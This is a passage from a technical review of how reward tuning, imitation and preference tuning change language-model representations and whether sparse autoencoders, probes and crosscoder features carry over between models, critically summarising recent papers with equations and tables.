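$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x,y_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y_1)\sum_{y_2}\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x,y_1)\Big] = 0,$$

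because the probabilities of all possible second words always sum to 1. The reward therefore does not push the model to stop using $B$. The model can still lose $B$ by accident, through the random choice of sampled answers or because the update to the first word changes weights that both words share. Supervised fine-tuning works differently. It pushes the second word towards the one in the reference answer, whether or not that word matters for correctness.

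A penalty for moving away from the starting model gives the network a positive reason to keep $B$. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is highest when

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{N(x)},$$

where $N(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model gets the first word right half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, a reward of 1 for the right word raises its probability to 88 per cent. The second word depends on $B$ exactly as before, so the ideal tuned model needs $B$ as much as the starting model did.

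### Embedding models built from reward-tuned models

In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared language models before and after tuning on automatically checkable rewards. They turned both versions into embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector for search and comparison. To do this, they removed the output layer, let every position draw on the whole text, averaged the final layer's representations, and then trained all the weights with InfoNCE on 1.6 million examples. The two embedding models in each pair differed only in their starting weights.

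The table shows how many points the tuned version gained or lost relative to its starting model, averaged over three runs of the contrastive training. The benchmarks cover multilingual tasks, code, and searches that require reasoning.

| Starting model and tuned version | Multilingual | Code | Reasoning search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
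| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, ProRL | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, PSR | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, Qwen3-0.6B (labelled supervised) | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

The reward-tuned versions score very close to their starting models, which scored between 46 and 60 on the multilingual benchmark. Chan and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they call them statistically identical, because the 0.67-point gain on code, though it hardly matters in practice, is more than twenty times the standard deviation across runs.

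The 12-point drop in the last row is poor evidence of a contrast between supervised and reward tuning. Chan and colleagues label Qwen3-0.6B as supervised without describing how its developers trained it. The row also covers only a single pair, and Qwen3-0.6B gained slightly more than any of the reward-tuned models on the other two benchmarks.

Equal scores after contrastive training are also weak evidence of what reward tuning preserved, because the contrastive stage updated every weight in the network 782 times and may have rebuilt something that reward tuning had damaged. Comparing the language models before this stage is more informative.

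### Coordinates, distances and probes

Chan and colleagues compare representations at three levels. At the strictest level, they check whether each coordinate (each number in the vector) still plays the same role. At the next, they ignore rotations and check whether the inputs are arranged in the same way, both overall and locally. At the last, they test whether a linear probe trained on one model works on the other.

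Their main reward-tuned example is ProRL, which was trained on mathematics for an unusually long time. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which was produced by supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the two isolates the reward stage but does not begin from a base model. For contrast, they also compare the distilled model with its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The test text consists of worked solutions to hard maths problems, 32 of which passed a correctness check.

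They compare coordinates by finding the rotation that best maps one model's representations onto the other's, then measuring how widely it spreads each coordinate. The score is 1 if every coordinate maps to a single counterpart and 0 if each spreads evenly over all of the other model's coordinates. In a representation with 1,000 coordinates, spreading each one evenly over ten of the other model's would give a score of 0.67.

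On the maths solutions, the two SimpleRL-Zoo models scored 0.95 and 0.99, while ProRL scored 0.16, just above the supervised pair's 0.11. Chan and colleagues describe ProRL's rotation as close to a one-to-one matching, though a score of 0.16 does not fit that description. But on general exam questions, ProRL scored 0.83 and the supervised pair 0.22. Long reward tuning seems to have rearranged the coordinates mostly on the kind of text it rewarded.

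Contrastive training raised ProRL's score on the maths solutions from 0.16 to 0.86. Chan and colleagues call this "manifold realignment" and treat it as a general effect. But the scores of the three other reward-tuned pairs fell, in one case from 0.81 to 0.59, so the effect may occur only after a lot of drift.

The overall arrangement, as measured by CKA, stayed similar after reward tuning and changed much more in the supervised pair. Reward tuning did change local neighbourhoods, but less than in the supervised pair. Chan and colleagues divide the number of neighbours two models share by the number that appear in either model's list, which gives lower values than the overlap score used so far. With ten neighbours per token, ProRL and its starting model scored 0.484, equivalent to sharing about 65 per cent of their neighbours. The supervised pair scored 0.068, or about 13 per cent.

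A small shift can produce this combination. Suppose four tokens lie on a line at 0, 1, 1.1 and 100. If the third moves to 0.9, the token at 0 gets a new nearest neighbour, while the large distances barely change. Gröger and colleagues found the opposite combination between vision and language models, where neighbourhoods gave the more robust evidence of agreement.

Chan and colleagues call the local changes irreversible because contrastive training did not undo them, and ProRL's score fell slightly, to 0.474. "Irreversible" is a strong word for the result of one training recipe. They also give no baseline from two reward-tuning runs that differ only in their random samples, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the reward and how much from chance.

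The probe test used a linear classifier trained to identify the topic of news stories from the starting model's representations, then applied without retraining to the tuned models. The classifier transferred better after reward tuning than after supervised tuning. Identifying news topics doesn't help a model earn a reward for maths answers, so this result is evidence against the idea that reward tuning strips out information the reward doesn't require. The test is also stricter than training a new probe, because the information has to remain readable in the same direction. But topic is a broad property that is easy to detect, and a subtler one might be less well preserved.

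### How far the models had moved

A model that hardly changes during tuning will keep its old information whatever the reward was. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the larger reward-tuned models in the SimpleRL-Zoo series were almost identical to their base models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between their activations on the same prompts, an angle of about one degree. For models that learned from a stronger model's reasoning, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96, or 16 to 38 degrees. The paper excludes the reward-tuned models because they changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

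Two of the four reward-tuned pairs in Chan and colleagues' embedding experiment use smaller models from the same series. The near-zero differences in those two pairs may therefore show only that this training recipe changed the models very little. ProRL is a more useful case because its coordinates clearly changed.

*PRISM* (2026) found a similarly small effect in three other models, which had gone through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reward tuning. CKA between the versions before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 at every layer on encyclopaedia articles, web text and maths problems. This rules out a large reorganisation, but the models could still have lost a faint feature, because that would hardly lower CKA. The paper used only 200 prompts of each kind, so part of the similarity may be due to chance.

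### Reward and imitation on the same problems

The pairs so far come from different developers, with different data and starting points. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. One version received a reward for correct final answers, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The other learned to imitate full solutions written by a larger model.

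Reward tuning and imitation both helped with mathematics, but their effects on other tasks differed sharply. On a common-sense test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78 per cent before tuning, 76 per cent after reward tuning and 30 per cent after imitation. On school science questions, the smaller model scored 79 per cent before tuning, 90 per cent after reward tuning and 52 per cent after imitation.

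To see what had changed inside, Shi and colleagues used a *sparse crosscoder*, an extension of the sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. It combines both models' activations for the same token into one list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder. If feature $k$ contributes the vector $d_k$ to a model's activations, its score is

$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1},$$

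where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A score of 0.5 marks a feature that both models share equally. A feature that only the tuned model has scores 1, and a feature that tuning has eliminated scores 0.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of tuning. Imitation also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable group near 0. Reward tuning produced few at either extreme. A crosscoder covering all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with a Llama model. This is good evidence that reward tuning eliminated less than imitation did, although the crosscoders covered only the middle layer. A score near 0 also doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost, because the tuned model may carry the same fact in another form.

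The two methods differed in other ways besides the reward. The learning rate was fifty times higher for imitation, which alone could explain much of the larger change. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which resembles what the imitating models had learned to write and may have made their new features easier to find. Both methods used the same problems, but tuning on rewards trained the model on its own answers, while imitation trained it on a teacher's. Someone who holds the third view would stress this last difference.

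Reward tuning also supplies less information than training on a teacher's solutions. It scored eight answers per problem as right or wrong, so the scores supplied at most 376,000 bits, or 47 kilobytes, over the whole run. A teacher's solution specifies every token, including many choices of wording that don't affect the answer. A small signal can still change the weights a lot, but it leaves much more of the model's behaviour unspecified.

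Shi and colleagues also report that features specific to imitation appeared early and persisted, while those specific to reward tuning kept changing. At each of five checkpoints, they listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. After reward tuning, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features. This is weaker evidence, because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and warn that separate crosscoders may learn different sets of features. If reward tuning barely changes most features, small errors could also determine which 50 rank highest.

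They also looked for the features behind the reward-tuned models' gains outside mathematics. They took five benchmarks, collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-tuned model got right, and kept the features that were much stronger in the reward-tuned model on all five. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the reward-tuned models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the questions. Raising them to a fixed high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers.

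Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the knowledge and that reward tuning strengthened the features needed to use it. That fits the other evidence, but their selection of questions exaggerates the effect. They chose questions on which the base model scores zero. On a benchmark with four options, even an intervention that made the model answer at random would raise its score to 25 per cent. On the one benchmark that they describe as having four options, the gains were 36 and 12.5 per cent. Repeating the intervention with randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain is specific to the features they strengthened.

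In *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning "fundamentally restructures" how models represent reasoning problems. Linear probes tended to predict answer correctness more accurately from reward-tuned models than from supervised ones. Replacing a layer's output with its average also did more damage in deeper layers of reward-tuned models, but about equal damage across the layers of supervised ones.

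These comparisons are between two kinds of tuned model and don't include the base model, so they do not show which kind of tuning caused the difference. Supervised tuning may have made correctness harder to read while reward tuning had no effect on it. If reward tuning made correctness easier to read, the objective view would have predicted that, because the reward depends on correctness.

### What reasoning training adds to each layer

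Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the changes that tuning made in one part of the network. The tuned model they studied, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, learned by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, so their results are evidence about imitating a reasoning model and only indirect evidence about tuning on rewards.

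Each transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a step called the MLP, which processes each position separately. Hu and colleagues put the base model's MLPs back into the tuned model and trained a small add-on for each layer to supply the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

The add-on $T$ has 8,192 features, very few of which are active at once. Every feature in $T$ describes something that tuning changed, whereas most crosscoder features are shared by both models.

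The model with the old MLPs and no add-ons differed from the tuned model on the most likely next token 28.5 per cent of the time. Add-ons with an average of 0.1 active features per layer and token cut this to 13.6 per cent, and those with 10 active features cut it to 9.2 per cent. The add-ons typically recovered between half and nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. The change in the MLPs' computation is thus much simpler to describe than the computation itself.

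An automatic judge sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48 per cent looked like ordinary language features, and 37 per cent responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6 per cent were directly connected with reasoning behaviour, such as producing the word "wait". Hu and colleagues collected the activating text from reasoning transcripts, so a high share of technical features is expected. A feature that responds to algebra shows that the tuned model does something new with algebra, but the base model may have represented the algebra just as well.

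About 5,600 features, or 2.4 per cent of the total, accounted for expressions of hesitation. Removing them shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. So a noticeable change in how a model writes can come from a small part of what tuning added, and may contribute little to how well the model performs.

### How the spread of variance changes

Another way to look for stripping is to ask how many directions a representation uses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measure this by the *effective rank*. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$th principal direction, the effective rank is

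$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

When two directions have equal variance, the effective rank is 2, and when the variance is split 90 to 10 per cent between them, it is 1.38. Li and colleagues computed effective rank for the last token in the final layer, using 15,000 passages of web text.

During pretraining, the effective rank of the models' representations collapses, grows two- to threefold, then falls again. The models' agreement with the statistics of short phrases peaks near the end of the growth phase, while most of the improvement in answering factual questions comes as the rank falls again. Li and colleagues reproduced these three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens.

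The path resembles the expansion and compression that Conklin and colleagues found in OLMo2 7B with their entropy estimate. But the two measures can give different results. Li and colleagues report a contraction in Pythia models of every size, while Conklin and colleagues found the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model still expanding when training ended.

Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after pretraining, through the three stages of the Tulu 3.1 recipe. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs, then fell steadily during tuning on checkable rewards. This fall is the result closest to the predicted stripping. But the reward stage always came last and used different data, so the order of the stages or the data may have contributed to the fall as well as the reward.

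Effective rank can also fall without any loss of information, since a direction can shrink and remain perfectly readable. Small directions can matter a lot. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions in OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97 to 16 per cent. Removing the largest directions had little effect.

After 2,400 steps of reward tuning, the model's answers were less varied. It solved more competition maths problems than its starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Reward tuning had made some correct solutions more likely and others too rare to appear. A model can lose possible outputs in this way and still keep every fact about its input.

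### Tuning on human preferences

Human preferences depend on accuracy, tone, relevance, length and more, whereas a reward for correct maths answers depends only on whether the answer is right. Even a strict version of the bottleneck view therefore predicts that a model tuned on human preferences will keep a broader range of information than one tuned on maths rewards.

The preference stage that Li and colleagues studied uses *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of answers directly. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

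$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x,y_w)}}{e^{s(x,y_w)} + e^{s(x,y_l)}}, \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Li and colleagues point out that the DPO loss is a contrastive loss with a single negative, and suggest that this is why the effective rank rises, as it does in contrastive training on images. The analogy is limited because DPO compares how far the model has shifted the probabilities of two answers. It never compares two representations, so it does not directly pull any together.

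Conklin and colleagues measured how strongly models separate preferred from rejected answers. They applied their entropy estimate to 10,000 examples of preference data, using the label "preferred" or "rejected" in place of the preceding text. Across 47 models, the resulting measure of preference information correlated with average performance on six benchmarks at 0.76, compared with 0.52 for how efficiently a model compresses web text. Preference information also predicted how well models follow precise instructions, with a correlation of 0.39, whereas compression did not.

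The correlation does not show that preference tuning improves performance. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their data are often more relevant or more correct, so a model that knows more will separate them better for that reason alone. Comparing models before and after tuning gives more direct evidence. Preference information was consistently higher after post-training in the Llama models and Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern. Post-training barely changed the estimated information about the input. Where it had an effect, it seems to have sharpened the distinction between preferred and other answers without compressing the rest of the information, though post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning.

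A language model's internal states hold some information about preferences even without training as a reward model. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a small reasoning model picked the preferred of two replies in about 61 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A nonlinear probe reached about 65 per cent. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) finds that replies with different preference labels have less similar representations than replies with the same label, and that the gap widens in deeper layers.

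### What reward models keep

Compared with a model that writes answers, a reward model is a stricter test of whether training strips out information the output doesn't need, because it outputs only a single score. If it kept only what affected the score, its final representation would need to hold only that score.

Reward models seem to keep much more than a total score. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) argues that their hidden states also reflect how answers relate to one another in meaning, and uses those states to refine the training signal for another model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models by probing them for six separate dimensions of preference, which would be pointless if they kept only the total. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes it possible to change how a reward model scores answers by adjusting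 the weights of individual features. Much of this information probably comes from pretraining, since reward models usually start from pretrained language models.

A reward model does not always score answers better when its representation keeps more information. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts: loss from differences between answers that the representation has merged, and loss from preferences that no single score can express.

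Suppose three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two-thirds of them prefer answer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences, and the best fit scores all three answers equally. The avoidable loss is about 0.08 bits per comparison. Merging the three answers into one representation gives exactly the same loss, so a reward model can't reduce its loss by distinguishing them.

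### Where reward does limit what a model represents

The clearest evidence for the stripping prediction comes from Chen and colleagues. In their theory, a model rewarded only for final answers can rely on a shortcut and ignore the reasoning. They tested models on 472 maths problems and on versions with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. When trained with a reward for final answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79 per cent on the ordinary problems and 44 per cent on the altered ones. When trained with a reward for each reasoning step, it scored 81 and 73 per cent. Two other models showed the same pattern.

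They then gave the models expressions in which familiar symbols had new meanings, such as "+" for multiplication. In the models rewarded for final answers, a linear probe could identify the printed symbol almost perfectly from the first layer, but its accuracy on the operation the symbol now stood for stayed near chance in every layer. In the models rewarded for each step, the probe could identify the operation from about layer 16 onwards.

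But this is not evidence that tuning removed information, because Chen and colleagues did not probe the models before tuning. If the base models also lacked a readable representation of the new operation, the outcome reward removed nothing and the stepwise reward added that representation. This explanation would fit the rest of the evidence better, and it would matter just as much to anyone who needs to monitor the model's reasoning.

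The evidence so far supports the prediction more strongly for what a reward causes a model to build than for what it causes the model to lose. News topics remained readable after long training on mathematics, and reward tuning left few features of the base model unused. Local neighbourhoods, the spread of variance and the range of answers did change. The most direct test would be to follow a faint property that the reward ignores, such as the writer's mood, from the base model through reward tuning, but none of the comparisons did this.

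Longer training could change the answer. In Chan and colleagues' comparisons, the coordinates moved most in the model trained longest, and Li and colleagues found that the effective rank kept falling as reward tuning continued. The accidental losses described at the start of this section should also accumulate with every update. Recipes such as *DAPO* omit the penalty that would otherwise pull the model back toward its starting point.

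A model trained on reward from random weights would have no earlier predictions to preserve. It would learn each feature because it helped earn reward, so the theory of reward-sufficient representations would be a better guide to what the model contains. None of the language models discussed here was trained this way. The nearest case is the encoder that Rakelly and colleagues trained from scratch on the fruit-catching game, but its objective involved no reward.

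## Whether interpretability tools and findings carry over between objectives

Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and then label its features, which can number in the millions across a family of models. Reusing an autoencoder and its labels on another model would save a lot of work. This looks promising for reward-tuned language models, because reward tuning seems to leave most of a model's features in place. But a tool can fail on a network even when the features it is meant to detect are still there.

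Suppose two networks both keep the bit $B$ from the toy case, one in the first number of its representation and the other in the second. A monitor trained to read $B$ from one network fails on the other, but swapping the two numbers makes it work again. Now suppose only one of the networks uses $B$ to choose its output. An explanation of that network's behaviour in terms of $B$ is false for the other network, even though both keep $B$.

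Four things might therefore carry over, and each needs its own evidence.

| What might carry over | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A trained tool, unchanged | It works about as well on the new network as a tool trained there, and its labels still fit |
| A tool, after a linear map or a refit | It does so on fresh data, with less effort than training a new tool |
| A feature | Its best match in the new network is about as close as the match between two autoencoders trained on one network |
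| An explanation | Changing the feature has the same effect on what both networks do |

The baseline for features matters because sparse autoencoders vary between training runs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) notes that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights find different features, and many features of one have no close counterpart in the other. A missing match between two networks is therefore weak evidence that their objectives preserve different information. A close match can also mislead, because two features can add the same direction to a representation and still respond to different parts of an image. The paper therefore tests matches on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP by removing each feature separately and comparing how the encoder changes.

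### From a base model to a tuned one

In 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three language models, then swapped them between versions without retraining. They replaced the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the next-token loss. In Mistral-7B and a small Qwen 1.5 model, the swapped autoencoder did almost as well as the model's own. It failed in the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, probably because chat tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual.

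However, the swapped autoencoders could not rebuild a few extremely large activations, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. These outliers made up less than 1 per cent of activations, but the errors spread through later layers, so the researchers left the outliers out of most tests. Training the Mistral autoencoder on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the problem, whereas training a new one had taken 800 million.

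Another test that year used models tuned for narrower purposes. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after tuning was 0.96 for a Mistral model tuned on mathematics and 0.67 for a Gemma model tuned on Python code. The base autoencoder still worked reasonably well on the Mistral model but much worse on the Gemma model. Cosine similarity therefore seemed to be a way to predict, with little computation, whether an autoencoder would carry over.

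*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows why a high cosine similarity is not enough. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, each on a different task, and ran an existing autoencoder on the activations from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the average cosine similarity at layer 22 of 26 for both the activations and the autoencoder's feature strengths.

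| Fine-tuning task | Activations | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The last task had only 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000. Feature strengths changed less in earlier layers, where their similarity never fell below 0.83.

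Both columns can be right because activations with a cosine of 0.96 can still differ substantially. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by a vector 28 per cent as long as either. If much of each activation is the same for every input, the change can affect most of the part that varies. Suppose an activation is $(10, 2, 0)$ before tuning and $(10, 0, 2)$ after. The 10 is constant, and the other two numbers are the strengths of two features. The cosine between the activations is $100/104$, or 0.96. An autoencoder that subtracts the constant part finds only the first feature before tuning and only the second after, so the cosine between the feature strengths is zero.

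Thresholds can also exaggerate small changes. The autoencoders that Chopra used set any feature strength below a learned threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* that fine-tuning changes some features much more than others. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths problems and found that 100 features accounted for a quarter of the total change in feature strengths. Change in the raw activations was spread more evenly. When they set the most-changed features to zero, maths accuracy fell quickly, while removing random features did little harm.

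Zhang and colleagues could also predict many of these features before fine-tuning. They gave the original model worked solutions in its prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most during fine-tuning. A similar forecast might help engineers decide which labels to recheck after fine-tuning, though the method misses almost half of the most-changed features.

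The swaps of 2024 mainly tested reconstruction, which is why they do not contradict Chopra. In the example with three numbers, the old autoencoder rebuilds both activations perfectly. **Good reconstruction shows that the old dictionary still covers the tuned model's activations, not that an input still activates the same features.**

Chopra attributes the fall in similarity to a change in the model, because the autoencoder stayed the same. But an unchanged autoencoder can also represent activations inaccurately when they differ from those it was trained on. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether each feature still responds to the inputs its label describes, and Chopra's labels all come from the model before this fine-tuning. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not start from a base model.

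Chopra also suggests that safety training is unusual because it disrupts more features in an early layer than in a late one (30 versus 10). This is weak evidence because the method lists ten features for each direction of change that stands out, so the counts show only that three directions stood out in the early layer and one in the late layer.

A feature dictionary trained on the base model seems to remain usable after reward tuning. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an autoencoder trained on web text from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guide reward tuning in mathematics and programming, without updating the autoencoder. After tuning, between 94.3 and 97.1 per cent of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the tuned models' top 1,000. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that reward tuning mostly reweights shared features, and Chan and colleagues' news-topic probe, which also carried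 over. However, this measure leaves out rare features, and a feature can stay in the top 1,000 while responding to different tokens, so the measure cannot be compared directly with Chopra's cosines.

Claims that tuning created a feature need particular care. A crosscoder, which describes two models with one list of features, may give a feature no weight in the base model, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives two reasons why such a "chat-only" feature may not be specific to the chat model. The penalty on feature activity can shrink a weak contribution in the base model to zero, or the crosscoder may describe the same information in the base model with other features. Either could explain some of the new features that Shi and colleagues found after imitation.

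Even a feature that is present in both models can have a different effect in each. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to a version tuned for reasoning, but not when added to the base model itself. The feature had carried over, but an explanation of backtracking based on it would be wrong for the base model.

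There is good evidence that an autoencoder can often be reused between a base model and its tuned version, at least when tuning has not changed the weights much. There is much less evidence that individual labels stay accurate, and the one explanation tested on both models did not carry over.

### Between models that predict text

Separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so a tool built for one is unlikely to work unchanged on another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned linear maps, each with a constant shift, between the activations of a small model and a larger one from the same family. They ran both models on the same text and trained one map in each direction to minimise squared error, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

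Such a map turns any linear tool for the small model into one for the large model. Suppose a feature of the small model has strength $\sigma(h_{\text{small}}\,w + c)$, where $h_{\text{small}}$ is the activation, $w$ and $c$ are the feature's weights and $\sigma$ removes weak or negative values. If the map estimates $h_{\text{small}}$ as $h_{\text{large}}P + b$, the strength becomes

$$\sigma\big((h_{\text{large}}P + b)\,w + c\big) = \sigma\big(h_{\text{large}}(Pw) + (bw + c)\big).$$

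This is a feature of the same form with new weights, $Pw$ and $bw + c$. The same substitution works for linear probes.

Chen and colleagues tested the linear maps by running the early layers of one model, mapping the result and passing it through the later layers of the other. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. Going from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). A linear map can therefore lose information that matters for prediction, even between models in the same family.

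The mapped autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model. This is partly because the smaller Pythia model has 512 numbers in each representation and the larger one has 768, so a mapped autoencoder cannot capture at least 256 directions in the larger model. Further training from a mapped autoencoder reached about 90 per cent of explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation for the map. For small dictionaries, the map could take more computation than it saved.

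Probes carried over better. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the small Pythia model's full activations and applied to the larger model's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did well on most of the tasks without retraining and came close to full accuracy after retraining.

Chen and colleagues also mapped steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Vectors for making Gemma answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions were less successful.

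Some kinds of feature also carried over through the map better than others. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that responded to every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features mostly carried over, while semantic ones tended to carry over either very well or badly. So even if a grammatical feature carries over, a feature about a specific topic may not.

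A few features did keep their function across models. One feature in GPT-2 small reduces the activity of an attention head (one of the parallel parts of a layer's attention step), and it also did this for a head in GPT-2 medium. But in the larger model it also increased the activity of another head, so the explanation from the small model was incomplete.

All of these models learned to predict text, and each pair had the same tokenizer and training data. The experiment varied model size but not the objective, so it provides good evidence about closely related predictive models but none about models trained on different objectives.

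In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to four base models of roughly 1 billion parameters each, from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They used one list of features for all four, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. They trained each model's features to reconstruct the activations of all four models. The shared list explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate autoencoders did.

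Training rewards agreement, so some of this similarity comes from the method. A fairer test is to freeze the feature list and its labels, then train only an encoder and decoder for a model that wasn't used to make them. Ognev and colleagues did this with a model from an unrelated laboratory and with an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. Both models did about as well with the frozen list as with their own autoencoders. This is strong evidence that the list can be reused by training a new encoder and decoder, though the test covered only small models and English text.

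The labels carried over less completely than you would expect from the reconstruction figures. Only 17 per cent of shared features had a label clear enough in at least one model to test on all four. Those labels scored 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across the models. Agreement on function was weaker still, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models in scores for how strongly each feature affects the output. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share features but partly use them in different ways.

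*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several language models into a common space and trains a single autoencoder there. It reports that this shared autoencoder keeps 93.8 to 98.8 per cent of the usefulness of separate ones, measured against a baseline of replacing the activations with zeros. This baseline is very lenient because zeroing damages the model so much. In the 2024 tests, zeroing a middle layer of Mistral-7B raised the loss by 8.67. If a model's own autoencoder raised the loss by 0.1 and a shared one raised it by 0.5, the shared one would still score 95 per cent despite adding five times as much loss.

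Methods that look for shared features may also miss differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model because standard crosscoders favour shared features. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism. Both models predict text, so the type of loss cannot explain these features. Differences in the training text or later tuning are much more likely causes, as the third view predicts.

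### Between contrastive and predictive encoders

Most comparisons across dissimilar objectives use images. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision models. SigLIP was trained contrastively to match images with text, DINOv2 to match different views of an image and to predict representations of hidden patches, and the third model to classify images. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three, including features for colours, parts of objects, dogs' faces and the faces of animals in a group.

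A feature can be active equally often in all three models but respond to different image patches. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was active at the same place in both other models only 27 per cent of the time on average. The same measure was 34 per cent for features active in SigLIP and 33 per cent for those active in the classifier. The models agreed more on the features that contributed most to the reconstruction, and the top hundred or so were active together between 50 and 80 per cent of the time. The models therefore share a core of important features but agree less on many others.

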